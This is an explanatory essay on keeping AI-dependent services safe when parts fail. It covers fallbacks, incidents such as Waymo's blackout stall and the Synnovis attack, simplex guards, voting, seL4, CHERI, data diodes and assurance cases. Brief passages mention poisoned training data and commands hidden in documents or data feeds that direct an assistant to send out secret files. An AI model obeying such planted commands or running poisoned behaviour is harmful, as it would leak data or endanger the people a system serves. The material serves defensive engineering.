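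The estimate of 2 hours assumes that whatever stops the AI leaves the fallback alone. If a power cut also puts out the radiologists' screens, they cannot help during those hours. Let *s* be the share of the outage time whose cause also disables the fallback. The hours without any service are

*U* = 44 × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.05)

| Share of outage time that also disables the fallback | Hours a year without any service |
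|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 25% | 13 |
| 50% | 23 |
| All | 44 |

If a shared cause accounts for only a tenth of the outage time, the result nearly triples. A hospital therefore needs to know what its fallback depends on to judge how much the fallback helps.

Shared causes of failure reduce the chain's total downtime, because the outages overlap. If all five services always failed at the same moment, the chain would be down for only 9 hours a year. But shared causes make duplicate servers less effective as backups. Two servers that fail independently, each available 99.9% of the time and able to do the job alone, are both down for about half a minute a year. If a tenth of each server's downtime comes from a cause that hits both, such as a faulty update, they are both down for about 53 minutes a year, roughly a hundred times as long.

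Yearly totals also don't show how long each outage lasts. Forty-four hours could be 44 one-hour outages or a single outage of nearly two days. A four-hour battery would cover all of the short outages, but only 9% of the long one.

### Driverless taxis at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out the traffic lights in much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis, which have far fewer crashes than human drivers in ordinary traffic, began stopping in the streets. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it the next day.

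Waymo wrote a few days later that its software treats a junction with a dark signal as one where everybody stops and takes turns. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes send a request to a person at a remote centre to confirm its choice. During the power cut, so many cars did this at once that the requests piled up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the jams.

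The remote staff were the fallback for the AI, and demand for them rose sharply because of the power cut. In an invented example, ten people support 1,000 cars, and each person can answer one request a minute. If each car asks for help once every five hours, three or four requests arrive each minute, and the staff can cope. If dark traffic signals make each car ask after every ten minutes of driving, the staff can still answer only ten requests a minute, so each car is helped once every 100 minutes and spends about 90 of those minutes standing still. The company would need more than 90 people to prevent the queue, and most of them would have nothing to do on almost all other days.

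Stopping and requesting help is a sensible fail-safe for one self-driving car that can't determine how to proceed, but not when hundreds of cars do it at the same time on streets that fire engines need. Tests of a single car would not have revealed this problem.

Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it means less human checking on a day when the streets are unusually confusing. It may well be the right tradeoff, given how many dark signals the cars handled.

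### A blood laboratory in London

On 3 June 2024 a ransomware gang locked the computers of Synnovis, a company that tests blood for several large hospitals in London. Synnovis could then handle tests and results only far more slowly than normal, and surgeons could not safely operate without knowing that matching blood was available. The hospitals' own buildings, staff and electricity were unaffected. Neumann included the attack in his survey of health-care risks later that year.

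The hospitals stayed open by giving up planned work to protect emergency care, which is a fail-soft response. The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures, according to NHS England. Staff went back to paper, and other laboratories took some of the urgent tests. Because doctors could not match blood as quickly as usual, they relied more on type O, which is safe for most patients, and the national blood service had to appeal for donors with that type. Several hospitals thus fell back on a stock shared by the whole country, which could hardly have covered a similar attack on every laboratory at once.

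In June 2025 the trust that runs King's College Hospital said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found that several factors contributed to the death, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. It did not find that the patient would otherwise have lived.

No AI is known to have played a part, but one that depended on the same laboratory would have been affected too. A program that monitors blood results for signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, would have had few results to analyze, and staff who had come to rely on its alarms might have taken the lack of them as a sign that patients were well.

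### Drones without a satellite link

Starlink, the satellite Internet service run by the American company SpaceX, failed around the world for about two and a half hours on 24 July 2025. Ukraine's army uses it to connect its units and send drone video to commanders. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said that Starlink was down along the entire front and that units had carried out combat missions without a video feed.

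Starlink has thousands of satellites, so it can lose many of them and keep working. But all of them relied on the internal software that runs the core of the network, which SpaceX blamed for the outage. As in the example of the two servers, the duplicates shared a cause of failure.

During the outage, units had to fight with less information. A pilot who controls a small drone by direct radio does not need Starlink to steer it, but without Starlink a commander many miles away cannot see the drone's video. Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose company makes a system that pools drone video, told Reuters that the outage showed the danger of relying on cloud services to command units. He wanted local communications that would work without the Internet.

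Nobody has reported that an AI failed in this outage either. In the same war, however, AI helps some drones keep working after they lose their link. Both sides jam radio and satellite navigation signals, and some drones now carry image-recognition software that can steer them over the last stretch to a target after the pilot loses contact. These drones depend less on the network than drones that a person flies the whole way.

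AI may serve as a fallback as well as need one, because a small model on board a drone, with its own camera, may keep working when everything outside has failed. But a pilot who has lost contact cannot call off the attack if the drone has picked out a bus instead of a lorry. Carrying on alone is plainly a benefit for a search-and-rescue drone, but the safer response for an armed one may be to abandon the mission, even though that gives the enemy a reason to jam the link.

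### Could the plant run by hand for two days?

In factories and utilities, the fallback is often a person operating equipment by hand. In November 2026, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, from an industry group called the OT Cyber Coalition, argued that keeping services running during disruption should become a central aim of American policy on AI security. It drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals and surveys them every year, has better figures on how ready plants are.

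Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) describes a 2026 survey of 696 practitioners. Only 15% of respondents said their critical processes could maintain safe production by hand for more than 48 hours without the central control system. Another 34% said they partly could, and 40% did not know.

The 15% may understate what plants can do. Help Net Security describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) calls them IT and security professionals. Someone who watches a plant's network for intruders might well not know whether the shift crew could run the boilers by hand, so part of the 40% may reflect whom SANS asked. Their not knowing would still be worrying, because they would have to decide whether to disconnect the control system during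 an attack.

Security chiefs were far more confident. All of those who answered expected their plants to keep running if attackers took over the company's whole office network. Of these, 38% expected to run indefinitely with the plant's systems isolated, and 62% expected to get by for a while on manual controls. SANS warns that this group was small. The chiefs were also asked about a less severe failure, because a plant that has lost its office network may still have its central control system, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. But only 14% of the chiefs reported routine technical tests that would support their confidence.

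Water utilities seem better prepared. In a separate survey by the SANS Institute, 61% of water facilities had tested manual operation and confirmed that it worked. The question did not specify 48 hours, and opening valves by hand is easier than running a refinery manually. The Minnesota utilities ran their equipment by hand in July 2026, and being able to do so is probably fairly typical of their industry.

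A 48-hour test is not extreme. In the previous year's SANS survey, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), recovery after an attack had been contained took at least two days in more than half of the incidents and more than a month in 19%. These percentages come from only about 70 incidents, and a plant may keep producing during recovery. But in the 2026 survey, 72% of incidents stopped a facility or a system, and one shutdown lasted a year.

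Some outages are permanent because the supplier has disappeared or abandoned the product. Of the 2026 respondents, 58% would have to shut down within a year if their main automation supplier disappeared, and only 10% could carry on indefinitely. Neumann's health-care survey includes patients with bionic eyes whose maker abandoned the technology. One patient learned of this second-hand. His implants still worked, but he did not know for how long. A hospital or utility that rents an AI by the month depends on its supplier at least as heavily, because the supplier can switch the model off.

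Many owners do not know how far their plants already depend on such services. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports another SANS survey, in which 37% of organisations had deployed or were testing AI to automate or control industrial processes. Of the AI systems in operation, 26% could send data or commands to the control system, mostly through a cloud connection, and respondents were unsure whether another 26% could. The AI company, the cloud company and the maker of the controllers each know their own part, but none of them documents what the combined system can do. Without knowing whether the AI can move a valve, an owner cannot tell what the valve will do when the cloud connection drops.

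### How AI can wear away its own fallback

The 95% coverage in the hospital example depends on the radiologists being able to do the work without the AI. That may no longer be true ten years after the hospital installs the system. The guidance on industrial AI from CISA and its partners warns that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to run equipment safely by hand.

The more reliable the AI is, the less practice operators get at running the plant without it. Suppose a plant needs one operator at the controls at all times, which takes about five people in rotation. If the AI is available 99.9% of the time, they run the plant by hand for about 9 hours a year in total, or less than two hours each. If a tenth of the operators also leave and are replaced each year, then seven years after the AI is installed, more than half of the crew will never have worked at the plant without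 it.

The owner may also cut staff, because the AI does work that used to need four people. One person can monitor the whole plant on a summary screen, but cannot stand at four valves at once. The only remedy the agencies list beside this risk in their table is to educate staff, which maintains their skills but does not replace the three people missing from the night shift.

If these changes cut the fallback's coverage from 95% to 50%, the time without service rises from 2 hours a year to 22, even though no machine has become less reliable. To get back to 2 hours by improving technology alone, the owner would have to raise the availability of each of the five services in the chain from 99.9% to 99.99%, which means cutting its downtime by 90%.

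CISA and its partners point out that AI can also delay recovery, because its decisions are hard to explain and this makes errors harder to diagnose. A crew that has not run the plant by hand for years would then have to run it by hand for longer.

The agencies give no measurements of skill loss, but there are some from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The drop appeared within months, even though the doctors had done the job for years without AI. The AI may not explain the whole drop, because the doctors were busier in the later period and the two groups of patients may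 have differed in ways that the researchers could not correct for.

AI is not to blame for the SANS result. Ordinary automation took over most control rooms decades ago, and only 37% of organisations in the other SANS survey had deployed or were testing AI for such work. Some processes have never had a manual mode that could last two days. Experienced staff are also leaving regardless of AI. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put operations at severe risk, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that a third were deploying AI or other automation to make up for staff shortages. Where organisations cannot hire anyone, AI does not replace a human fallback, because there was none. Much of this investment also goes into spotting threats, which does not change the manual controls.

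AI weakens the incentive to keep the remaining staff. A plant manager can see the cost of a fourth operator every month, but the benefit only when the AI or its network fails, perhaps once in several years.

Regular practice is the obvious answer. In a SANS survey, 46% of organisations that test their recovery plans every year and include plant systems in them thought they could restart their most important facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are predictions, and firms that practise probably differ in other ways too. Exercises also often involve the wrong people. While 83% of security chiefs said that exercises must include the office IT security team, only 58% said the same of plant managers and front-line operators.

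The people who run a system also have to be available when it fails. In his 2000 report, Neumann described how administrators at his institute noticed a computer at Fort Huachuca, an army base in Arizona, sending a stream of misdirected requests to one of their machines. When they complained, their counterparts at the base replied, in effect, that it was after three on a Friday afternoon and that the base had handed the work to a contractor who might or might not be available.

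## Designs that rely less on the AI and its network

If the people who could take over from an AI may be out of practice or off duty, the equipment has to limit the damage by itself. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two ways to do this. Engineers can try to make sure the AI itself can be trusted, by training it carefully, examining it and building restraints into it. Or they can trust it as little as possible and surround it with guards, simpler components that check what the AI does and override it when necessary.

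Guards are attractive mainly because they are small. Suppose an AI sets the speed of an infusion pump. A guard that never lets the pump deliver more than 5 millilitres an hour needs only a few lines of code, which an engineer can read in full, whereas the AI may have millions of weights that nobody can interpret. The guard also stays the same when the manufacturer updates the AI, and it still works if an attacker has altered the AI, as long as the attacker can't alter the guard too.

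A guard also makes testing more useful. Suppose the AI gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the guard lets through one dangerous command in 10,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous command reaches the pump once in ten million hours. Showing this by running a single pump would take more than 3,000 years. But testers could send the guard 30,000 dangerous commands, one a minute, and see within three weeks whether it blocks them all.

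The case for assuring the AI itself is that a guard prevents only the harms that somebody has specified. A cap on the dose, for example, does not stop the AI from giving a patient too little. No simple rule can guard a tumour detector, because a program that could recognise a missed tumour would itself be a tumour detector. Guards also tend to act crudely, by stopping a pump or braking hard, so an AI that seldom needs correcting is safer and more useful. A guard can also malfunction, for example by stopping an infusion that the patient needed.

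Bloomfield and Rushby welcome work on the AI itself and expect many systems to combine it with designs that rely less on the AI, but they object to relying on such work alone. In 2024 they examined safety frameworks from AI companies and governments and found no mention of guards or layers of defence. The frameworks' remedy for a faulty model was to adjust the model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to a fox guarding the henhouse.

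### When the guard has to see

Some guards can work without AI because the danger is easy to measure. Protection systems in nuclear plants set limits on pressure, temperature and flow, and do not need a detailed picture of the core. If an unmanned aircraft is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace, an ordinary navigation system can check its position and an ordinary autopilot can turn it back. An enemy might defeat this guard by jamming satellite navigation, and the guard would not stop an armed aircraft from attacking the wrong vehicle inside the block.

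A self-driving car is much harder to guard. A simple guard program could check whether the car's next move would hit a person or vehicle if it had an accurate map of everyone and everything nearby, since that check is mostly physics. But the car has to build the map from its cameras and other sensors, and nobody knows how to do this well without machine learning. If the AI misses a pedestrian and the guard uses the AI's map, the guard won't stop the car from hitting that pedestrian.

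The guard could have its own, cruder way of detecting danger, such as a radar that triggers the brakes when anything solid is ahead. Many ordinary cars already have a similar system. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which such systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all effective against sideways collisions at junctions. Making the guard more sensitive would catch more dangers, but the car would also brake more often for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

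Even a crude guard can be worth having. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that checked only for a solid object ahead would not have needed to classify her. The car's manufacturer had fitted automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving.

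Nuclear engineers make a crude shutdown system more tolerable by putting another layer of protection in front of it. The control system runs the plant efficiently. If the plant drifts towards a limit, a second system brings it back without stopping it. The shutdown system acts only if both fail. The second system makes shutdowns rare. It needs less assurance than the shutdown system because the plant's safety does not depend on it.

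Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the same arrangement for cars. Suppose the driving AI classifies an object on the road as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency guard would detect an obstruction when the car got close and brake hard. A middle layer, using AI that treats every unidentified object as an obstacle, could change lanes well before then. This would make the ride smoother, but the emergency guard would still have to catch whatever both AIs miss, and nobody has yet built one that recognises every danger on the road without AI.

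Sometimes it is easier to change the system's job than to build a safeguard for the original one. A driverless shuttle bus that shares the street needs to recognise cyclists, prams and dogs, but a much simpler safeguard is enough if the bus runs on its own fenced track.

### A controller, a backup and a switch

The best-known way to combine an AI with a guard is the simplex design. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, explain that engineers first proposed it as a way to try out complicated new controllers on dangerous equipment. The design has an AI controller, a simple controller that engineers can assure, and a monitor that switches between them. It works as follows:

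1. The AI controller reads the sensors and proposes an action, such as opening a valve.
2. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe if the AI had its way until the next check.
3. If it could, the AI's command goes through.
4. If it could not, the monitor disconnects the AI, and the simple controller takes over.
5. When the system is well away from danger, the monitor may reconnect the AI.

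*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The AI can propose any action, but it controls the machinery only while the monitor allows it. The simple controller doesn't have to do the job as well as the AI, and might only bring the machine to a safe stop.

The monitor must act while recovery is still possible, which can be long before anything looks wrong. Suppose an AI controls the inlet valve of a water tank whose level must not exceed 10 m. The tank fills at up to 0.2 m a minute, the valve takes 3 minutes to close, and the level sensor may be wrong by 0.1 m. The guard must then start closing the valve when the sensor shows

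10 − (0.2 × 3) − 0.1 = 9.3 m

At that reading, the true level could be as high as 9.4 m. It could rise another 0.6 m while the valve closes, so in the worst case the water stops at 10 m.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which break no limit, from recoverable states, in which the simple controller can still keep the system within its limits from then on. A level of 9.8 m is admissible, but it is not recoverable if the tank is filling at full speed. A guard that acted only when the level reached 10 m would always be too late.

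The 9.3 m figure is correct only if the guard reads the sensor continuously. If it takes a reading only once a minute, the water could pass 9.3 m just after one reading and rise another 0.2 m before the next, so the guard would have to act at 9.1 m. With a valve that closes in 30 seconds, a guard that reads the sensor continuously would not have to act until 9.8 m. The owner could then use nearly the whole tank, which no change to the AI could make possible with the slow valve still in place.

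The calculation is reliable only if its assumptions are correct. If a storm fills the tank at 0.3 m a minute, a guard that acts at 9.3 m could let the water reach 10.3 m, even though its program has no fault. The error is in the requirement, and wrong requirements were also the source of the software-related accidents in modern airliners.

If the monitor reconnects the AI as soon as the reading falls below 9.3 m, the AI may immediately start filling the tank again, and the valve will open and close all day. The monitor can avoid this by waiting until the level has fallen to, say, 8.5 m.

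The tank's simple controller only has to close a valve, but other machines need a controller that can do more. Nesti and colleagues built the simplex design for a pendulum that has to balance upright and for a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. For the pendulum, they could calculate which positions and speeds the simple controller could recover from. The rover could meet situations that are hard to capture in equations, so they set limits on, for example, its speed and its distance from obstacles. In both cases the backup prevented failures caused by the AI. These were small laboratory machines, though, and the rover's limits depended more on the engineers' judgement than the pendulum's did, as limits for a lorry in traffic would to an even greater degree.

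Engineers also disagree about how much they must prove beforehand. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), one school requires them to prove a great deal about the simple controller, the monitor and the switching rule. Another does not assume that the backup is safe. The machine keeps computing new backup plans and checking whether each is safe. If one fails the check, the machine follows the last plan that passed. This would suit a drone, which seldom has one fixed action that is always safe, but the check needs an accurate model of the drone and a computer fast enough to keep up.

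### What the guard must not share

The guard for the tank protects it from a bad AI, but whatever the two have in common can disable both.

| Shared with the AI | How the tank overflows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | It reads 1 m too low, so at a true level of 10 m the guard sees 9 m and does nothing | A second sensor of a different type |
| Network | The guard sends the command to close, and an intruder blocks it | A direct wire to the valve |
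| Computer | A crash or an intruder stops both programs | A separate computer |
| Valve | It sticks open | A second valve or an overflow pipe |

*Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of ways to keep computer-controlled machines working under attack, points out that the simplex design does not address falsified sensors or timing faults. This is a large gap because sensors can easily agree and still be wrong. Some of the dependencies they share are hard to spot. For example, if a technician calibrates both of the tank's level sensors against the same faulty ruler, both will have the same error.

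Separate computers cost money, and on a small drone they add weight. Nesti and colleagues therefore put the AI and the guard on a single chip, separated by a hypervisor, a small program that divides one computer into several isolated ones. The AI runs on one side under Linux, which they treat as untrustworthy, and the other side handles the sensors, motors, monitor and simple controller. An attacker who takes over the Linux side would still have to get through the hypervisor to reach the other side. But if the chip overheats or loses power, both sides stop. BlueBox, a drone design described in the *Systemization of Knowledge* survey, puts the guard on separate hardware. This is the better choice wherever there is room for it, such as beside a water tank.

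The best guard for the tank may have no software. When the water reaches 9.3 m, a float can open a switch that cuts the power to a valve, and a spring then closes the valve. Nobody can reach the float over a network, and the valve also closes in a power cut. Floats can stick, so someone has to lift this one by hand now and then to check that the valve closes. The owner can also check for hidden connections between the guard and the AI by unplugging the AI's sensor, network and computer in turn and testing whether the guard still works.

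### Three machines and a vote

Neumann's warning can sound like the claim that a system is only as good as its parts. That is true of a chain, in which every link has to hold, but redundancy can make a system considerably better than any of its parts. Suppose three computers each make the same decision, each is wrong 1% of the time, and the system does what at least two of them say. It goes wrong only when two or three computers fail together. If their failures are independent, the chance of this is

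3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 0.03%

where *p* is 0.01. Three mediocre computers and a vote make about one-thirtieth as many mistakes as one computer.

The gain shrinks quickly if some failures have a shared cause that makes all three computers wrong at once.

| Share of each computer's failures that hit all three | Chance that the vote is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03% |
| 1% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 0.12% |
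| 50% | 0.51% |
| All | 1% |

If a tenth of the three computers' failures are shared, the vote is wrong four times as often as it would be if none were, and most of its mistakes come from the shared cause. A fourth or fifth computer with the same weakness would hardly help. If all three run the same program, an input that defeats one defeats them all, and the vote gives no protection against an attacker who finds it. Voting is a good defence against chips that wear out, since they rarely wear out at the same moment.

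The natural remedy is to have different people write the three programs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in the 1980s, in the experiment with 27 programs mentioned earlier. Students at two American universities each worked from the same specification to write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Most of the programs were very good, and six made no mistakes in a million tests. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times as many as if the programs had failed independently, and eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

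The experiment showed that using several versions of a program can greatly reduce failures, although people often cite it as proof that writing them is useless. On average, a single program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. A vote among three programs picked at random would have failed on about 37, or one-nineteenth as many. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

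There is little reason to expect AI to do better. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes shared faults and design faults as common in learned components. Three companies may train their models on the same public collection of scans, and all three models will then have difficulty with a tumour that is rare in that collection. Bloomfield and Rushby think that combining different models generally makes a system more reliable. But they also think that testing can't show that the models fail independently, for the same reason that it can't show that a system fails at most once in a billion hours.

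A very simple guard largely avoids this difficulty because it may have no design faults, in which case it has no design failures that could coincide with the AI's. Suppose engineers put the chance that the guard has any design fault at 1%, and the AI would overfill the tank once in 1,000 fills. Even if a faulty guard failed every time the AI did, the chance of an overflow on any one fill would be at most one in 100,000. The engineers need strong grounds for the 1%, and the guard's sensor and valve can still wear out, but the engineers don't have to assume anything about which inputs are hard for both the AI and the guard.

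Another way to keep one attack from hitting every copy of a controller is to stagger when the copies process their input. *Systemization of Knowledge* also describes BFT++, a design in which a backup controller receives the same sensor input as the main one, but after a delay. If a malicious message crashes the main controller, the backup has not yet processed that message and can skip it when taking over. This works because pumps and vehicles have inertia, so they can coast briefly on slightly old commands. The design would not help against a message that makes the controller choose the wrong pressure without crashing, because only a crash reveals the attack.

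### A component that tells two stories

The voting described so far assumes that a faulty computer sends every recipient the same wrong answer. In a worse fault, called a Byzantine fault, it sends different answers to different recipients. Suppose computers A, B and C each control a pump, and all the pumps must run at the same speed. A's reading calls for "fast" and B's for "slow". C, which an attacker controls, sends "fast" to A and "slow" to B. A now has a two-to-one majority for "fast" and B has one for "slow", so their pumps run at different speeds.

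A and B could compare what C told them. But when B reports that C said "slow", A cannot tell whether C lied to one of them or B is lying about C. With a fourth computer, the three healthy ones can exchange reports, and the majority settles what C is taken to have said. In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport, who then worked at Neumann's institute, proved the general rule. To reach agreement despite *f* components that may behave in this way, a system needs at least

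*n* = 3*f* + 1

components, so four can tolerate one such fault and seven can tolerate two. Digital signatures relax the rule, because C cannot deny a message that it has signed. The rule also does not apply when all three computers send their answers directly to a single device that takes the majority, although everything then depends on that device.

The rule limits how many components may be faulty, whatever the reason. If one exploit works on all four computers, *f* is four, and the system would need 13 computers, at least nine of them immune to the exploit. Designers therefore still need computers that differ from one another, or computers that are much harder to break into.

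### What a proof can guarantee

Every design in this section relies on a boundary holding, such as the hypervisor between an AI and its guard. The best-known attempt to make such a boundary trustworthy is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls which memory and devices each program may use. In 2009 seL4's developers completed a computer-checked mathematical proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of code behave exactly as specified. They later proved that, on some processors, the kernel also keeps programs from altering or reading one another's data without permission.

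The original proof took about 20 person-years, which explains why nobody has done the same for Linux, with its tens of millions of lines of code. The proof also assumes that the processor works as documented, that a small amount of startup code is correct, and that whoever sets up the system gives each program the right permissions. If an engineer gives the AI permission to write to the guard's memory, seL4 will allow it. The proofs also do not rule out timing leaks, in which one program learns something from how long another takes.

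CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, protects memory in hardware. Neumann helped lead the project. In an ordinary processor, a program that knows an address in memory can often read or write whatever lies next to it. If a program sets aside 16 characters for a patient's name and an attacker sends 200, the rest may overwrite the program's instructions about what to do next. With CHERI, each address carries limits that the program cannot forge or widen, so the processor blocks any attempt to write past the 16 characters.

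CHERI's memory protection could matter a great deal, because Microsoft and Google have each attributed about 70% of the serious security flaws in some of their main products to errors in handling memory. It does not stop an attacker who uses a stolen password or hides a command in a referral letter. It also tends to turn a break-in into a crash, which is an improvement for a records database but may not be for a ventilator. CHERI protects the main processor, but most large models run on graphics cards.

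DARPA tested such methods in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. At the start, a red team hired to attack the systems could take control of a small quadcopter. The researchers then rebuilt its software with the help of proofs. The red team tried again with six weeks and the full source code, and found no way to take control.

The programme then moved to Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. This time the red team started with control of the part of the computer that ran the camera, which seL4 separated from the rest. The team could crash the camera's software, but it could not break out of that part or disturb the flight.

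These results are impressive compared with the weapons tests that GAO reviewed, where teams with less help took over most systems. The evidence is limited to particular attackers who failed over a few weeks, and proofs about software would not have stopped someone from jamming the helicopter's radio. But the results show that engineers can keep an intruder in one part of a real aircraft from reaching the controls. A guard on a shared computer needs the same kind of separation.

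By 2026 seL4 had long been in use outside the laboratory. It is free, a foundation maintains it, and companies can build products on it. CHERI is at an earlier stage. Neumann's 2022 column in Communications of the ACM reports that Arm, the British chip designer, was supplying boards with a CHERI processor called Morello for experiments. Other companies have since started to offer small CHERI processors for embedded devices, but a hospital cannot add the protection to machines it already owns. The column also mentions DARPA's plan for PROVERS, a programme to make proofs practical for systems of realistic size. PROVERS has since started, and the need for it suggests that most software is still far from having such proofs.

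A trustworthy foundation limits what a bad model can reach and protects a good model from other software on the same machine, but it doesn't make the AI's answers right. Neumann wrote in the same column that a trained network "can do no better than the data it is fed". If someone has poisoned a tumour detector's training data, a verified kernel on a perfect chip will run the poisoned model exactly as its developers delivered it.

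### Data out, nothing back in

Many uses of AI in a plant do not require the AI to control anything. CISA and its partners give the example of a program that would predict generator failures 30 days in advance. The program needs readings from the generator, but with a month's notice, someone can read its warning and book an engineer. A connection back into the plant would save a few minutes but would also give an intruder a way in.

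A data diode physically removes that way in. In a common version, an optical fibre connects a device with a light source on the plant's side to a device with a light detector outside. The plant can send readings out, but the outside device has no light source to send anything back. An attacker would have to add hardware to break into the plant through the diode. A firewall can also block incoming traffic, but it relies on software rules, which an administrator can set wrongly and an attacker may be able to change.

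The one-way link makes it harder to send data reliably. Computers normally confirm that they have received a message, and the sender repeats it if no confirmation arrives. No confirmation can come back across a diode, so the plant has to send everything more than once to reduce the chance of losing it. If one reading in 1,000 goes missing and the plant sends each reading twice, it loses only one in a million, provided that the losses are independent. If the outside device is switched off for an hour, every copy sent during that hour is lost and the plant will not know, but a missing hour hardly matters for a forecast a month ahead.

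The diode also closes only one route into the plant. The plant still needs software updates, and contractors bring in laptops and memory sticks. The AI's advice also reaches the plant through the people who act on it. An attacker who controls the AI could have it report that a failing generator is healthy, or send engineers to take apart one that is working well. The plant's own alarms, which do not depend on the AI, should still detect the failing generator, though with much less than 30 days' notice.

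An AI that adjusts a valve every few seconds cannot work from outside a plant whose diode only lets data out, because its commands have to get in. It has to run inside the plant, with a guard. A diode that only lets data in can be useful to armed forces, whose main worry is often leaks. An assistant on a secret network could receive public maps and weather reports through it. Even if one of them contained a hidden command to send secret files to an outsider, the files could not leave through the diode.

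## How a deployment can be judged, and what the rules require

A power company may have a one-way data link, a guard and a tested fallback, but it still has to decide whether they are enough for the AI it wants to install. Engineers set out the reasons for such a decision in an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. An assurance case for a system with AI in it needs six things:

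- **Claim:** something that could turn out false, such as "the program will give 30 days' warning of at least three-quarters of generator failures". Nobody can test "the AI is safe".
- **Boundary:** what counts as part of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people often include only the equipment or the algorithm, and leave out the staff and organisations that deliver the service.
- **Dependencies:** everything the claim needs in order to be true, such as working sensors, a network and a supplier that stays in business.
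- **Evidence:** tests, proofs, inspections and records of use.
- **Assumptions:** the conditions under which the evidence holds, including the worst storm or the most capable attacker that the system should withstand.
- **Conditions for withdrawal:** the events after which the owner will switch the AI off.

Whoever writes the case for a system's safety usually wants it to succeed, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards. In their method, reviewers can record doubts about any step of the argument, and the writer must refute each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Somebody may also write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe.

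They also want reviewers to ask how much a piece of evidence should change anyone's mind. Suppose a company thinks it equally likely that a program is good or bad, and then learns that the program has passed a test. The chance that it is good is now

*P*(good | pass) = *g* / (*g* + *b*)

where *g* is the chance that a good program passes and *b* is the chance that a bad one does. If the test used records from mostly healthy generators, a bad program might pass 80% of the time and a good one 95%. The pass then raises the company's confidence only from 50% to 54%. A harder test that a bad program passes only 10% of the time would raise it to 90%.

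The best evidence shows that an accident is impossible, not just unlikely. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor exploding like a bomb. Nobody has to estimate the odds of that, because the core does not contain enough fissile material. Similarly, if no wire connects a company's AI to a generator, the company need not estimate how often the AI would send the generator a dangerous command.

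### Advice about a generator

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners describes an invented company that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures and hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk the company lists is that a wrong prediction could lead someone to replace equipment too early. It does not list the risk that the program will miss a failure, which could be much more expensive.

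The example also leaves out a comparison that the agencies recommend on the same page, which is to ask whether an established technology would meet the owner's needs before turning to AI. Suppose a company has 200 generators, and 20 of them fail in a typical year. A surprise failure stops a generator for 14 days, while a repair planned in time takes two days and a false alarm leads to one day of inspection. An AI that checks every generator once a month catches 80% of failures before they happen, and a simple vibration alarm catches 60%. Each raises 24 false alarms a year.

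| | Surprise failures | Failures caught in time | False alarms | Days lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning system | 20 | 0 | 0 | 280 |
| Vibration alarm | 8 | 12 | 24 | 160 |
| AI | 4 | 16 | 24 | 112 |

The AI cuts downtime by 60%, or 168 days a year, which is well above the target of 25%. But the vibration alarm cuts it by 43%, so the AI saves 48 more days a year than the alarm. The company should buy the AI only if those 48 days are worth more than its fees, the staff time it needs and the risks it adds.

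To collect evidence, the company could let the AI make predictions for a year without acting on them. If it predicted 16 of the 20 failures, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, so a year's results alone would not be enough to show that it is better than the vibration alarm. Records of old failures would help if the developers had not trained the AI on them.

The case for physical safety is fairly easy to make at this level of authority. The AI works on exported data and cannot reach the generator, which keeps its own alarms and shutdown equipment. The case mainly assumes that the company continues its ordinary inspections. If the company drops them because the AI seems to make them unnecessary, the AI becomes more critical even though its authority has not changed.

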